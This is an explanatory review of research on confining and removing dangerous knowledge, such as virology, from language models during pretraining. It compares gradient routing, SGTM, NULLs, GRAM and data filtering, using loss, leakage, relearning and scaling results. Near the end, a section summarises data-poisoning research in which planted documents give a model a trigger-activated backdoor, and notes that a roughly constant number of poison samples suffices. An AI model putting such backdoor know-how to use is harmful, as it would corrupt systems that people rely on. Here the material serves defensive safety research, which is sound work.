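1. Expand: add new, randomly initialised neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget text, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that mainly the new neurons learn to predict them. All other tokens update the whole model.
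3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

They tried it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. To imitate imperfect labelling, they labelled only some of these stories and treated the rest as retain text.

The case for expand, route, ablate over data filtering depends on labels being incomplete. When some labels were missing, routing raised the loss on forget stories by more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. (Loss is the model's average prediction error, so a higher loss on forget text means more forgetting.) With half of the stories labelled, the rise was about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering, according to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an online essay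 that argues for the method. With every story labelled, filtering held up best under retraining, and routing was no more robust than RMU after a correction for the general damage it had done. Performance on the retain stories also fell as Cloud and colleagues routed more data.

### The virology test

Cloud and colleagues also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "RNA", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After ablation, they fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps, then retrained it for 20 steps on two examples of hazardous biology text from the WMDP project and recorded the lowest loss.

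| Test text | Original loss | Loss after ablation | Loss after fine-tuning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Ablation alone hurt performance slightly more on general text than on biology, so the model had come to rely on the reserved neurons for all kinds of text. Biology was the worse affected only after further training, when the loss remained 0.182 higher than before ablation on biology and 0.032 higher on general text. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token was therefore about 17% lower on biology and about 3% lower on general text.

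The effect went beyond the 20 words. When Cloud and colleagues left those tokens out of the calculation, the biology loss was still 0.171 higher than before. But a short repair and two examples, which is a mild relearning test, reversed nearly nine-tenths of the initial rise. Without a filtered model of the same size for comparison, it is hard to say how much virology the model retained. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also sensitive to the choice of tokens, neurons and mask values.

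### Absorption

Routing 20 tokens affected predictions of many others. Cloud and colleagues found a similar result in a model of 303 million parameters when they routed only the token "California" to a single position in the hidden state. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

They explain such results by absorption, the tendency of unlabelled forget data to update the parameters already specialised on that subject. Suppose the reserved neurons have learned about influenza from labelled articles. When the model trains on an unlabelled article about influenza, those neurons are active and help predict its words. The remaining error is small, so the ordinary neurons receive little pressure to learn the same facts. Training instead strengthens the reserved neurons, which makes them more useful for the next unlabelled article.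 The essay adds that the reserved region must be large enough to hold the knowledge, or the model will store some of it elsewhere.

Absorption requires the reserved parameters to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, a design with one MLP for labelled forget text and another for everything else. The second MLP alone processed the unlabelled forget stories and learned from them. Deleting the forget MLP raised the loss on forget stories only when every one of them was labelled. The same problem could arise in a mixture-of-experts model, where a reserved expert can absorb unlabelled text only if the router sends that text to it.

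A reader who replied to the essay doubted that absorption would keep knowledge confined, because gradients that flow back through the reserved weights also reach earlier layers, which might learn the same material. The reader estimated a probability of about 63% that a network would still learn a significant amount of the unwanted behaviour. The objection applies most directly to the original method, which masks only a few layers.

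A real classifier may also miss a whole type of dangerous document. The experiment on children's stories did not test this, because the unlabelled part was a random sample of the forget set and so closely resembled the labelled part. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) had some success despite systematic gaps in the labelling, but they removed unwanted behaviour learned in fine-tuning, not knowledge.

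### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking (SGTM), a stricter form of gradient routing, in December 2025. SGTM reserves parameters in every block. Reserving an MLP unit reserves its row of W_up and its column of W_down. Reserving an attention head reserves the matrices that compute its attention and its slice of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. All other weights, normally including the embeddings, are ordinary.

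The developer then divides the training text into three groups. Text that a classifier confidently assigns to the unwanted subject is forget data, and some text clearly about other things is retain data. The rest stays unlabelled, including any text on the unwanted subject that the classifier missed.

| Training text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (learning) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
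| Forget | Uses the whole model | Sets the gradients of ordinary weights to zero | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole model | Normal | All |
| Retain | Sets the reserved weights to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |

The model trains on the retain data without its reserved weights, so deleting them later does less damage. The reserved weights are active on the unlabelled data and can learn from it, which makes absorption possible. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

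SGTM masks the gradients of parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the values that neurons pass on. A very small MLP shows why this matters. It has one input, a reserved hidden unit and an ordinary one. The input is 1. The incoming weights are 1 for the reserved unit and 2 for the ordinary one, so the units take the values 1 and 2. Their outgoing weights are 3 and 1, and the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If the error rises by 1 whenever the output rises by 1, the gradients on a piece of forget text are:

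| Gradient for | No masking | Activation gradients masked | Parameter gradients masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved unit's incoming weight | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reserved unit's outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary unit's incoming weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary unit's outgoing weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Input, passed back to earlier layers | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Masking the ordinary unit's activation gradient still lets its outgoing weight learn from the forget text. It also reduces the gradient passed to earlier layers from 5 to 3, so the reserved weights there learn from a distorted gradient. SGTM computes every gradient correctly and then discards those for ordinary weights. Labelled forget text therefore cannot change ordinary weights, and the reserved weights in earlier layers receive the correct gradient.

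When Shilov and colleagues tried the original method on their Wikipedia task, the finished model's losses were similar to those a weakly filtered model had reached only 20% of the way through training. A version of SGTM that left the output matrices of the MLP and attention layers unmasked did better on retain text than full SGTM, but it removed less biology knowledge for a given retain loss.

### Removing Spanish

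The test with Spanish and English stories let Shilov and colleagues control the labelling errors exactly. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens. They labelled a quarter of the English text as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. They moved varying shares of the Spanish stories from the forget data to the unlabelled data.

Ablation can make Spanish words so improbable that the model's loss on Spanish text is high even if much of its knowledge of Spanish is easy to recover. To prevent this, Shilov and colleagues adjusted each model's output before measuring the loss, using one number per vocabulary entry, fitted to both English and Spanish text.

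At every labelling rate tested, SGTM preserved more English and removed more Spanish than the original method. It also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the classifier missed any Spanish text. When the classifier missed 1%, SGTM's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. But SGTM learned English less well than filtering did, finishing with about the same English loss as the model whose filter missed 1% had reached after 80% of its training.

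SGTM's advantage in forgetting was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text, and it disappeared when the classifier caught all of it. SGTM also confined knowledge more tightly as Shilov and colleagues increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They used the same task to look for absorption directly. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories with all masks switched off, and measured the relative gradient norm, the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights:

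relative gradient norm = |gradient| ÷ |weights|

Without this division, the reserved weights would be hard to compare with the much larger set of ordinary weights. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved weights, and English stories mainly updated the ordinary ones. The reserved weights also received far stronger updates from Spanish than from English. This is the pattern we would expect from absorption, because the procedure was no longer directing the Spanish updates.

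The evidence is weaker for the ordinary weights. Their updates from Spanish were nearly as large as their updates from English, although the removal results suggest that they learned little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues note that the norm measures only the size of an update, not its direction. The test also shows what happens once the model has separated the languages. Early in training, the reserved weights have not yet learned any Spanish, so nothing directs the updates from unlabelled Spanish stories to them.

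### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia task is harder and more realistic than the Spanish one because biology shares most of its vocabulary with medicine, chemistry and everyday English, while Spanish shares few words with English. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. In each of the 16 blocks, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article one topic, so biology in an article about medicine went unlabelled.

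To make the losses easier to interpret, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training computation, which let them convert any loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. The aim is a high penalty for biology.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
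| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

After SGTM, the model knew as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation, compared with about 5% for the weak filter. SGTM also kept much more related knowledge than the strict filter. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 6% penalty in general knowledge for SGTM. The filtered models have negative penalties because the computation they saved on biology was used for other subjects.

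These figures do not clearly favor SGTM, because the weak filter removed nearly as much biology knowledge as SGTM by this measure, did little harm to related subjects and improved general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues defend SGTM because it had higher biology loss than the weak filter at any given level of retain loss, and because they expect a filter's errors to matter more in large models. They found a similar pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology.

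According to an appendix, the model's penalty on biology was already 85% before ablation, so it had learned the subject poorly, and the reserved weights may never have held much of it. Because so few weights were available for biology, much of the final result comes from preventing learning, and only part of it from deletion. This does no harm if the developer wants a model without biology. But gradient routing could also produce two models from one training run, a full version for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else, and a full version with so little biology would be of limited use to the researchers.

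Shilov and colleagues also tested looser masking, which reserved 256 MLP units per block and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP output matrices as well. The penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% after it. The full version had learned far more biology than under stricter masking, and ablation now accounted for most of the removal, but more biology also remained afterwards.

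### Relearning

The relearning test supports the view that SGTM prevents or removes knowledge instead of suppressing it. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM, RMU and the weak and strict filters in the same way, by fine-tuning all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the model reached the baseline's biology loss.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
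| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Recovering biology knowledge after SGTM took about two-thirds as much text as the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data.

But SGTM's model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took checkpoints from partway through the two filtered models' training, when their general loss was slightly higher than SGTM's final general loss, and fine-tuned them on biology in the same way. SGTM took about as many steps to reach the baseline as the weakly filtered checkpoint, and its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered checkpoint's for roughly the first 100 steps.

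General weakness therefore doesn't explain why SGTM resists relearning about as well as weak filtering. The check gives less support to the tie with strict filtering, which SGTM was ahead of only in the early steps. SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, and then the two curves converged. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had erased some biology knowledge only superficially.

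Biology loss also rose moderately across many individual tokens. If it had instead risen sharply on only a few technical terms, the average would have increased without the model losing much knowledge.

### Isolating single sources

SGTM needs a separate set of weights for each subject that a developer may want to remove. This is practical for a handful of subjects. With four, a developer could produce all 16 combinations of kept and removed subjects from one model. It would not work when a publisher or a private person asks to remove one document among millions. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces NULLs, a type of model designed for such requests.

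Each MLP layer in a NULL has a backbone of neurons that every document uses and a pool of "sink" neurons. A random-number generator seeded with the source's name picks a small, fixed subset of the sinks for each source. The main experiment used 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, with 100 of the sinks assigned to each source. Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source.

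Training used no labels for which facts were specific to an article. When a fact appears in only one article, the backbone learns it slowly, because updates from every other article interfere. The article's sinks face much less interference and learn the fact first. Once they can predict it, the backbone has little left to learn, just as in absorption, where the neurons that learn something first leave little for the others to learn. Each article that repeats a fact reinforces it in the backbone, so facts that appear in many articles collect there.

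Ghosal and colleagues measured recall with the truth ratio, the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length. They counted a ratio above 1 as recall. To unlearn an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The ratio fell close to zero for most facts found only in the removed article and barely changed for facts that other articles shared. The average ratios closely matched those of a model retrained without the article, while gradient ascent and NPO damaged recall of both kinds of fact at similar rates.

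In another test, the sources were 5,000 clusters of web pages and one set of *Harry Potter* books. With the books' sinks switched off, the model relearned the text about as slowly as a model that had never trained on it. Fine-tuning reversed NPO's unlearning within 10 steps. On four general benchmarks, the NULL averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

What a NULL can forget depends on how its sources are defined. If each article is a source, facts about a pathogen that appear in several articles are stored in the backbone and remain after any one of those articles is removed. This suits copyright claims but not the removal of hazardous biology. To remove dangerous virology, a developer would have to define it as a single source before training, which requires the same labels as SGTM. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that requests matching no predefined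 source remain an open problem.

If the weights were public, users could switch the sinks back on, as they could with EMO's experts. To prevent this, the developer would have to erase the sinks, and each one is shared by about 75,000 articles. Erasing one article's sinks removes only about 1 in 80 of any other article's sinks, but erasing those of 100 randomly chosen articles would destroy roughly 72% of the pool. Permanent deletion therefore suits a few large sources better than many small ones.

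Ghosal and colleagues object that gradient routing stops a model from learning jointly across sources. This is only partly true of SGTM, in which forget text passes through the whole model and unlabelled text can update every weight. But labelled biology text does not update the ordinary weights, and the 85% penalty before ablation suggests that this substantially hurts learning. NULLs share more, since all sources train the same attention layers and backbone. This sharing may make removal of a broad subject less complete. Shilov and colleagues tried a variant of SGTM with shared attention layers, similar to an earlier design on which NULLs build. On the Wikipedia task, the variant kept more general knowledge than SGTM but had a worse balance of forgetting and retention than SGTM or either filter.

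### Isolating groups of related text

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), a workshop paper, works at a level between single documents and one chosen subject. Its method, clustered gradient routing, groups the training text by meaning, without human labels, and divides the model's parameters into separate blocks. A small router then learns which block should receive most of the gradient from each group. Unlike the router in a mixture-of-experts model, this one affects only learning, so every token still passes through all the parameters when the model makes a prediction.

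To forget a document, the developer freezes this router and applies an ordinary unlearning method to the one block that holds the document's group. On the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, this preserved more of the model's usefulness than the same kind of unlearning on an ordinary model, with about the same amount of forgetting. Because the last step is ordinary unlearning, the method may have the same weakness to relearning, whereas SGTM deletes the reserved weights.

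### Limits of the evidence

These experiments used Spanish, Wikipedia biology and *Harry Potter* as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and none removed a dangerous ability from a model that had one. The stand-ins are more common or easier to recognise than instructions for making a weapon. Shilov and colleagues note that biology probably makes up a larger share of their training text than hazardous material does of real data. With fewer examples, the reserved weights might specialise too late or too weakly to absorb unlabelled text.

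Most of the results are also measured in prediction loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so nobody could test whether a higher biology loss meant fewer correct answers about dangerous biology. A model could become worse at predicting biology articles and still retain the few facts that matter to an attacker.

Some unwanted knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. In a simple example, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits, using only the digits 5 to 9, then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the compressed versions. The decoder reconstructed 0 to 4 as accurately as 5 to 9, because the features the network had learned from 5 to 9 were enough to describe 0 to 4. General biology might likewise give a model much of what it needs to work out dangerous biology,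 however well training confines what the model learns from explicitly dangerous text.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that removal doesn't prevent this, because a capable model can read a technical document and apply it without having learned its contents in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering has this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it. Removal protects best against people who would depend on the model for dangerous information, and less against those who already have a relevant paper and want help understanding it. Shilov and colleagues therefore propose SGTM as one safeguard among several, but open-weight models have few others, which makes this limitation serious for them.

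## Does the confinement hold as dense models grow?

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM only in small models, and it's unclear whether confinement would hold in much larger ones. A larger model's ordinary weights might pick up more from forget text that the classifier missed. But a larger model might also separate subjects more sharply, so that the reserved weights absorb more of that text.

### Leakage in SGTM

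Shilov and colleagues used the Spanish stories to measure how much the ordinary weights learn from unlabelled forget text. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. The resulting curve converts any Spanish loss into a number of Spanish tokens. They then looked up the loss of an SGTM model after ablation and calculated its leakage:

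leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training data

One run left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After ablation, the 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on every Spanish token that the filter misses.

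Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, with more training text for the larger ones. At every labelling rate, larger models leaked less. In the largest, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The reserved part had 64 MLP hidden units per block in every model, which is an eighth of the units in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest.

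However, leakage is a ratio, so it can fall even as the ordinary weights learn more Spanish. The 64-million-parameter model trained for about eight times as many steps as the 8-million-parameter one at the same batch size, so at a given labelling rate it saw about eight times as much unlabelled Spanish. Unless its leakage was less than an eighth of the smaller model's, its ordinary weights still learned the equivalent of more Spanish tokens than the smaller model's did.

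The measured leakage may also be too low. For this experiment, Shilov and colleagues omitted the output adjustment they used in their other Spanish tests, so some of the high Spanish loss may reflect knowledge the model could easily recover. They did not measure leakage on the harder task of removing biology knowledge.

### GRAM

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues introduced a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), and tested it on dense models of up to 5 billion parameters. They designed it so that developers could offer several versions of one model, each with different subjects removed.

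GRAM adds a small module to every MLP layer for each subject that the developer may want to remove. Each module is itself an MLP, and the layer adds up the outputs:

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

The core is a full-sized MLP that always runs. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on a batch of text determines which parts run and which are updated.

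| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core weights, sometimes with one random module | All the parts that made the prediction |
| Labelled with a subject | Core weights and that subject's module | The module always, the core weights sometimes |

The core weights include the attention layers and embeddings as well as the core MLPs. In the main experiment, a random module was switched on for 20% of general batches, which helps keep general performance steady whichever modules are on. Half of the labelled batches updated the core weights. SGTM is stricter because labelled forget text never changes the ordinary weights. To remove a subject after training, the developer deletes its module.

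GRAM's results are evidence about scale in dense models, not about routing. Every token passes through the whole core, and deleting all the modules leaves an ordinary dense transformer. GRAM has no learned router and does not choose modules token by token, although an earlier ICML abstract, also titled *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, called it a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts".

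### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues convert each loss into a compute ratio to compare results across subjects and model sizes. Their baseline is an ordinary dense model of the same size, trained on all the text. The ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to reach the same loss as the model under test.

To calculate it, they recorded the baseline's loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fitted a curve:

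L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are the fitted values. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss, and so

compute ratio = step for the tested model's loss ÷ step for the baseline's final loss

Suppose that for virology A is 8, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 8 × 10,000^(−0.1), or 3.18. If another model has a virology loss of 3.41 after removal, the baseline's curve reaches that loss at about step 5,000, so the compute ratio is 0.5. A loss of 3.66 corresponds to step 2,500 and a ratio of 0.25. A good removal method keeps the ratio near 1 on everything the model should know and makes it as low as possible on the removed subject.

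A compute penalty of 38%, as Shilov and colleagues measure it, corresponds to a ratio of 0.62. The two measures are not strictly comparable, though, because Roland and colleagues fitted each curve to the training of a single model size, not to finished models of several sizes.

### GRAM at a single size

Roland and colleagues began with a 26-million-parameter model and 2 million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. They compared GRAM with data filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forget text. These are the compute ratios:

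| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering in every column. The ratio for filtering is 0.78, even though the filtered model never saw a story on the removed topic, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same words and grammar as any other children's story.

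Results on the same stories depended heavily on the training settings. When the core weights never learned from labelled batches, the ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When they always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Letting the core learn from a subject makes the full model better at that subject but leaves more of that knowledge behind after deletion. Random modules should also be active on only some batches of general text. When one was active on every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio on general text fell to 0.79 after they were removed.

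For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Four subjects had modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, which is closer to how rare hazardous text is than biology's 3.7% share in the Wikipedia experiment. The general text included scientific papers on other subjects, so that a model couldn't appear to know virology just because it had learned the format.

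Data filtering took five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with general text only and four with one subject each. GRAM produced all five from a single run and closely matched the filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from a removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and recorded the lowest loss. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, but fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

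They also found that, within single sentences, deletion raised the loss on specialised words, such as "viral" and "scission", and hardly changed it on ordinary ones. A precise removal should produce this pattern, but MaxEnt produced it too, so the pattern doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of small matrices added to the existing weights, on each subject. GRAM was better when the model needed several subjects at once. Its virology performance stayed the same with all four modules active, while combining four adapters made the model worse at everything.

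A developer publishing open weights may not need this flexibility. If the aim is one model without dangerous virology, a single filtered training run is enough, so GRAM's saving over five runs is irrelevant. For that developer, GRAM's main potential advantage over filtering is handling text that the classifier missed.

### When half the labels are missing

To simulate incomplete labelling, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text and trained models of 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM trained the core and all four modules together on that half.

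With every subject removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, as Shilov and colleagues do for SGTM, but say that this explanation needs direct investigation.

The result supports the case for confinement over filtering, with some reservations. To get it, Roland and colleagues had to change the architecture that worked with complete labels, shrinking each module from 10% of the baseline's MLP width to 1.25%, and the core MLP to 95%. Like Cloud and colleagues in their test with children's stories, they also removed labels at random, so the result doesn't show whether the modules would absorb a whole type of text that a classifier misses. In a blog post, also titled *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*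 (2026), Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

They ran this test at only one size, so the trend in SGTM's leakage from 8 million to 64 million parameters is still the only evidence here on whether absorption gets stronger as models grow.

### Seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

With complete labels, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM, LoRA and data filtering at seven model sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, and 2 and 5 billion. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and kept the four special subjects at 1% of the general text. At each size, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

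GRAM and LoRA stayed close to data filtering at every size. All three methods kept general performance near the baseline, and their compute ratios on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. The larger models also recovered less of the lost performance in the relearning test.

To explain the widening gap, Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by learning grammar, common words and the habits of academic writing. It can learn all of these from general text, so removing nuclear physics from its training makes little difference. A large baseline has already mastered general language, and more of its further improvement comes from the physics itself. A filtered model can't learn the physics from general text, so it falls further behind.

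If this is right, the widening gap doesn't show that GRAM confines knowledge better in larger models, because the gap also widened for filtering, which has no modules to confine knowledge in. GRAM stayed close to filtering while the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, which is better evidence that it transfers across scale.

### How reliable is the trend?

The upper end of the trend depends on few runs. Roland and colleagues trained three models per method at each size below 2 billion parameters, but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion, so they can't tell how much the results at the two largest sizes would vary between training runs.

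The 5-billion-parameter model was also unusual in that its compute ratio on virology, with the virology module on, was well above the trend. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they trained it. Training on a large batch requires processing it in portions and adding their gradients together. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text diluted the updates to the modules, so the team compensated by training on three or four times as much text on the special subjects. At 5 billion parameters, they prevented the dilution but kept the extra text, and the virology module learned more than they intended.

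A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Without the extra text, preventing the dilution raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the ratio on removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly therefore probably doesn't explain the wider gap on removed subjects. Still, the procedure for the largest model differed from the one used for the six smaller models, so it is a weaker end point for a trend.

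The relearning results have a more basic problem, because the fine-tuning sample stayed at about 0.5 million tokens while the training text grew. The table compares that sample with the amount of text on each special subject in the training mixture before any extra sampling.

| Model size | General text | Text on each special subject | Relearning sample as a share of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
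| 50 million | 0.96 billion tokens | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 20 million | 2.6% |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 249 million | 0.2% |

The attacker had more than a fifth as much text as the baseline had used to learn the subject at the smallest model size, but only a five-hundredth as much at the largest. Some of the apparent gain in resistance must come from this difference, and Roland and colleagues say they expected it. A fixed sample is a fair model of an attacker with little data, but it can't show how well a large model would withstand someone with a large collection of virology papers. Shilov and colleagues' relearning test, which had no fixed budget, would be more informative here.

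The compute ratio can also make removal look safer than it is, because it compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines know more. Roland and colleagues warn in their blog post that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The 5-billion-parameter baseline had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest baseline and was trained on about 100 times as much text, so training it took about 10,000 times as much computation. Suppose the ratio on a removed subject fell from 0.6 in the smallest model to 0.3 in the largest. The largest model would still predict that subject as well as a baseline trained with about 5,000 times as much computation as the baseline that matched the smallest model.

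For safety, a model's absolute level of knowledge matters more than its gap from an unfiltered model of the same size, because a person trying to make a pathogen more dangerous can use whatever the model knows. Some of the absolute improvement in prediction loss probably comes from better general English, which the loss can't separate from knowledge of virology. None of the GRAM models were tested on questions about the removed subjects, so it is unclear how much useful knowledge survived.

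Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. That training updates the weights after GRAM has separated the subjects, so it could weaken or strengthen the separation.

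### Data filtering in larger models

GRAM closely follows data filtering when labels are complete, so evidence on how filtering scales is also indirect evidence about GRAM. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They labelled text with classifiers, which make mistakes, rather than by its source, as Roland and colleagues did.

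They compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops a whole web page if the classifier labels it medical. A token filter keeps the page and excludes only the medical words from training, either by ignoring the model's errors on them or by also hiding them from the model. If a history article contains a paragraph on the symptoms of cholera, the token filter can remove the symptoms and keep the history.

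Both filters became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model could match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the token-filtered model's loss with less than a seven-thousandth. In Roland and colleagues' terms, these would be compute ratios of about 0.03 and 0.0001, far lower than any that GRAM reached. Much of the difference probably arises because Rathi and Radford removed unrelated words from their medical test text, so general English couldn't raise the score of a model that knew no medicine. The lower ratios fit Roland and colleagues' explanation of why removal looks weak when the test text is full of ordinary language.

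Rathi and Radford point out that loss also favours a token filter unfairly, because the model is never trained to produce medical words. They therefore tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions too. The filtered models scored around the level of guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse on other subjects. This is stronger evidence than loss alone, but it comes from only one model size.

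In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering in a larger model. According to Rathi and Radford, this model of 6.9 billion parameters was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than the best safeguards added after training. Filtering can evidently work in models much larger than GRAM's largest. But the result doesn't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective with scale, because it covers only one model size and compares filtering with weaker safeguards rather than with filtering in a smaller model. Another drawback, which Shilov and colleagues note, is that the study's hazardous-biology classifier removed more than 8% of the training data, much of it harmless.

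### Does a constant number of missed documents matter?

Research on data poisoning gives a reason to worry about the documents that a filter misses. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models ranging from 600 million parameters on 6 billion tokens to 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed for a successful attack stayed roughly constant, so the extra clean text did not protect the larger models.

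Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters. If 6 billion tokens of text contain 1,000 hazardous documents, a filter that misses 2% of them misses 20. In 260 billion tokens with the same proportion of hazardous documents, it misses about 870. A model that needs a fixed number of documents to learn something dangerous is much more likely to get them from the larger collection. A leakage of 0.007 would reduce the effect of those 870 documents to that of about six, but nobody has measured leakage near this scale.

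However, a backdoor is only loosely analogous to a body of knowledge. An attacker can repeat one simple association in every poisoned document. The trigger may appear nowhere else in the training text, in which case nothing contradicts that association. Documents that a filter misses by accident are varied, and each may contain a different fact. Learning enough virology to be dangerous requires many facts and the ability to combine them. The poisoning result is more relevant to a single critical detail, such as a laboratory step that recurs in several missed papers.

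Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that filtering put larger models further behind an unfiltered baseline, even with imperfect classifiers. They also found that a poor classifier can be highly effective with enough pretraining computation, if the developer sets it to flag more text and accepts losing more harmless material. This is compatible with the poisoning result, because a larger filtered model can fall further behind its baseline and still learn more from the documents the filter misses.

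Souly and colleagues' finding is therefore a reason to test how missed documents affect larger models, but it isn't evidence that filtering or confinement will fail in them. To test this directly, researchers could add the same number of unlabelled hazardous documents to the training data of models of several sizes, apply filtering, SGTM or GRAM, and then ask the models questions that only those documents answer.

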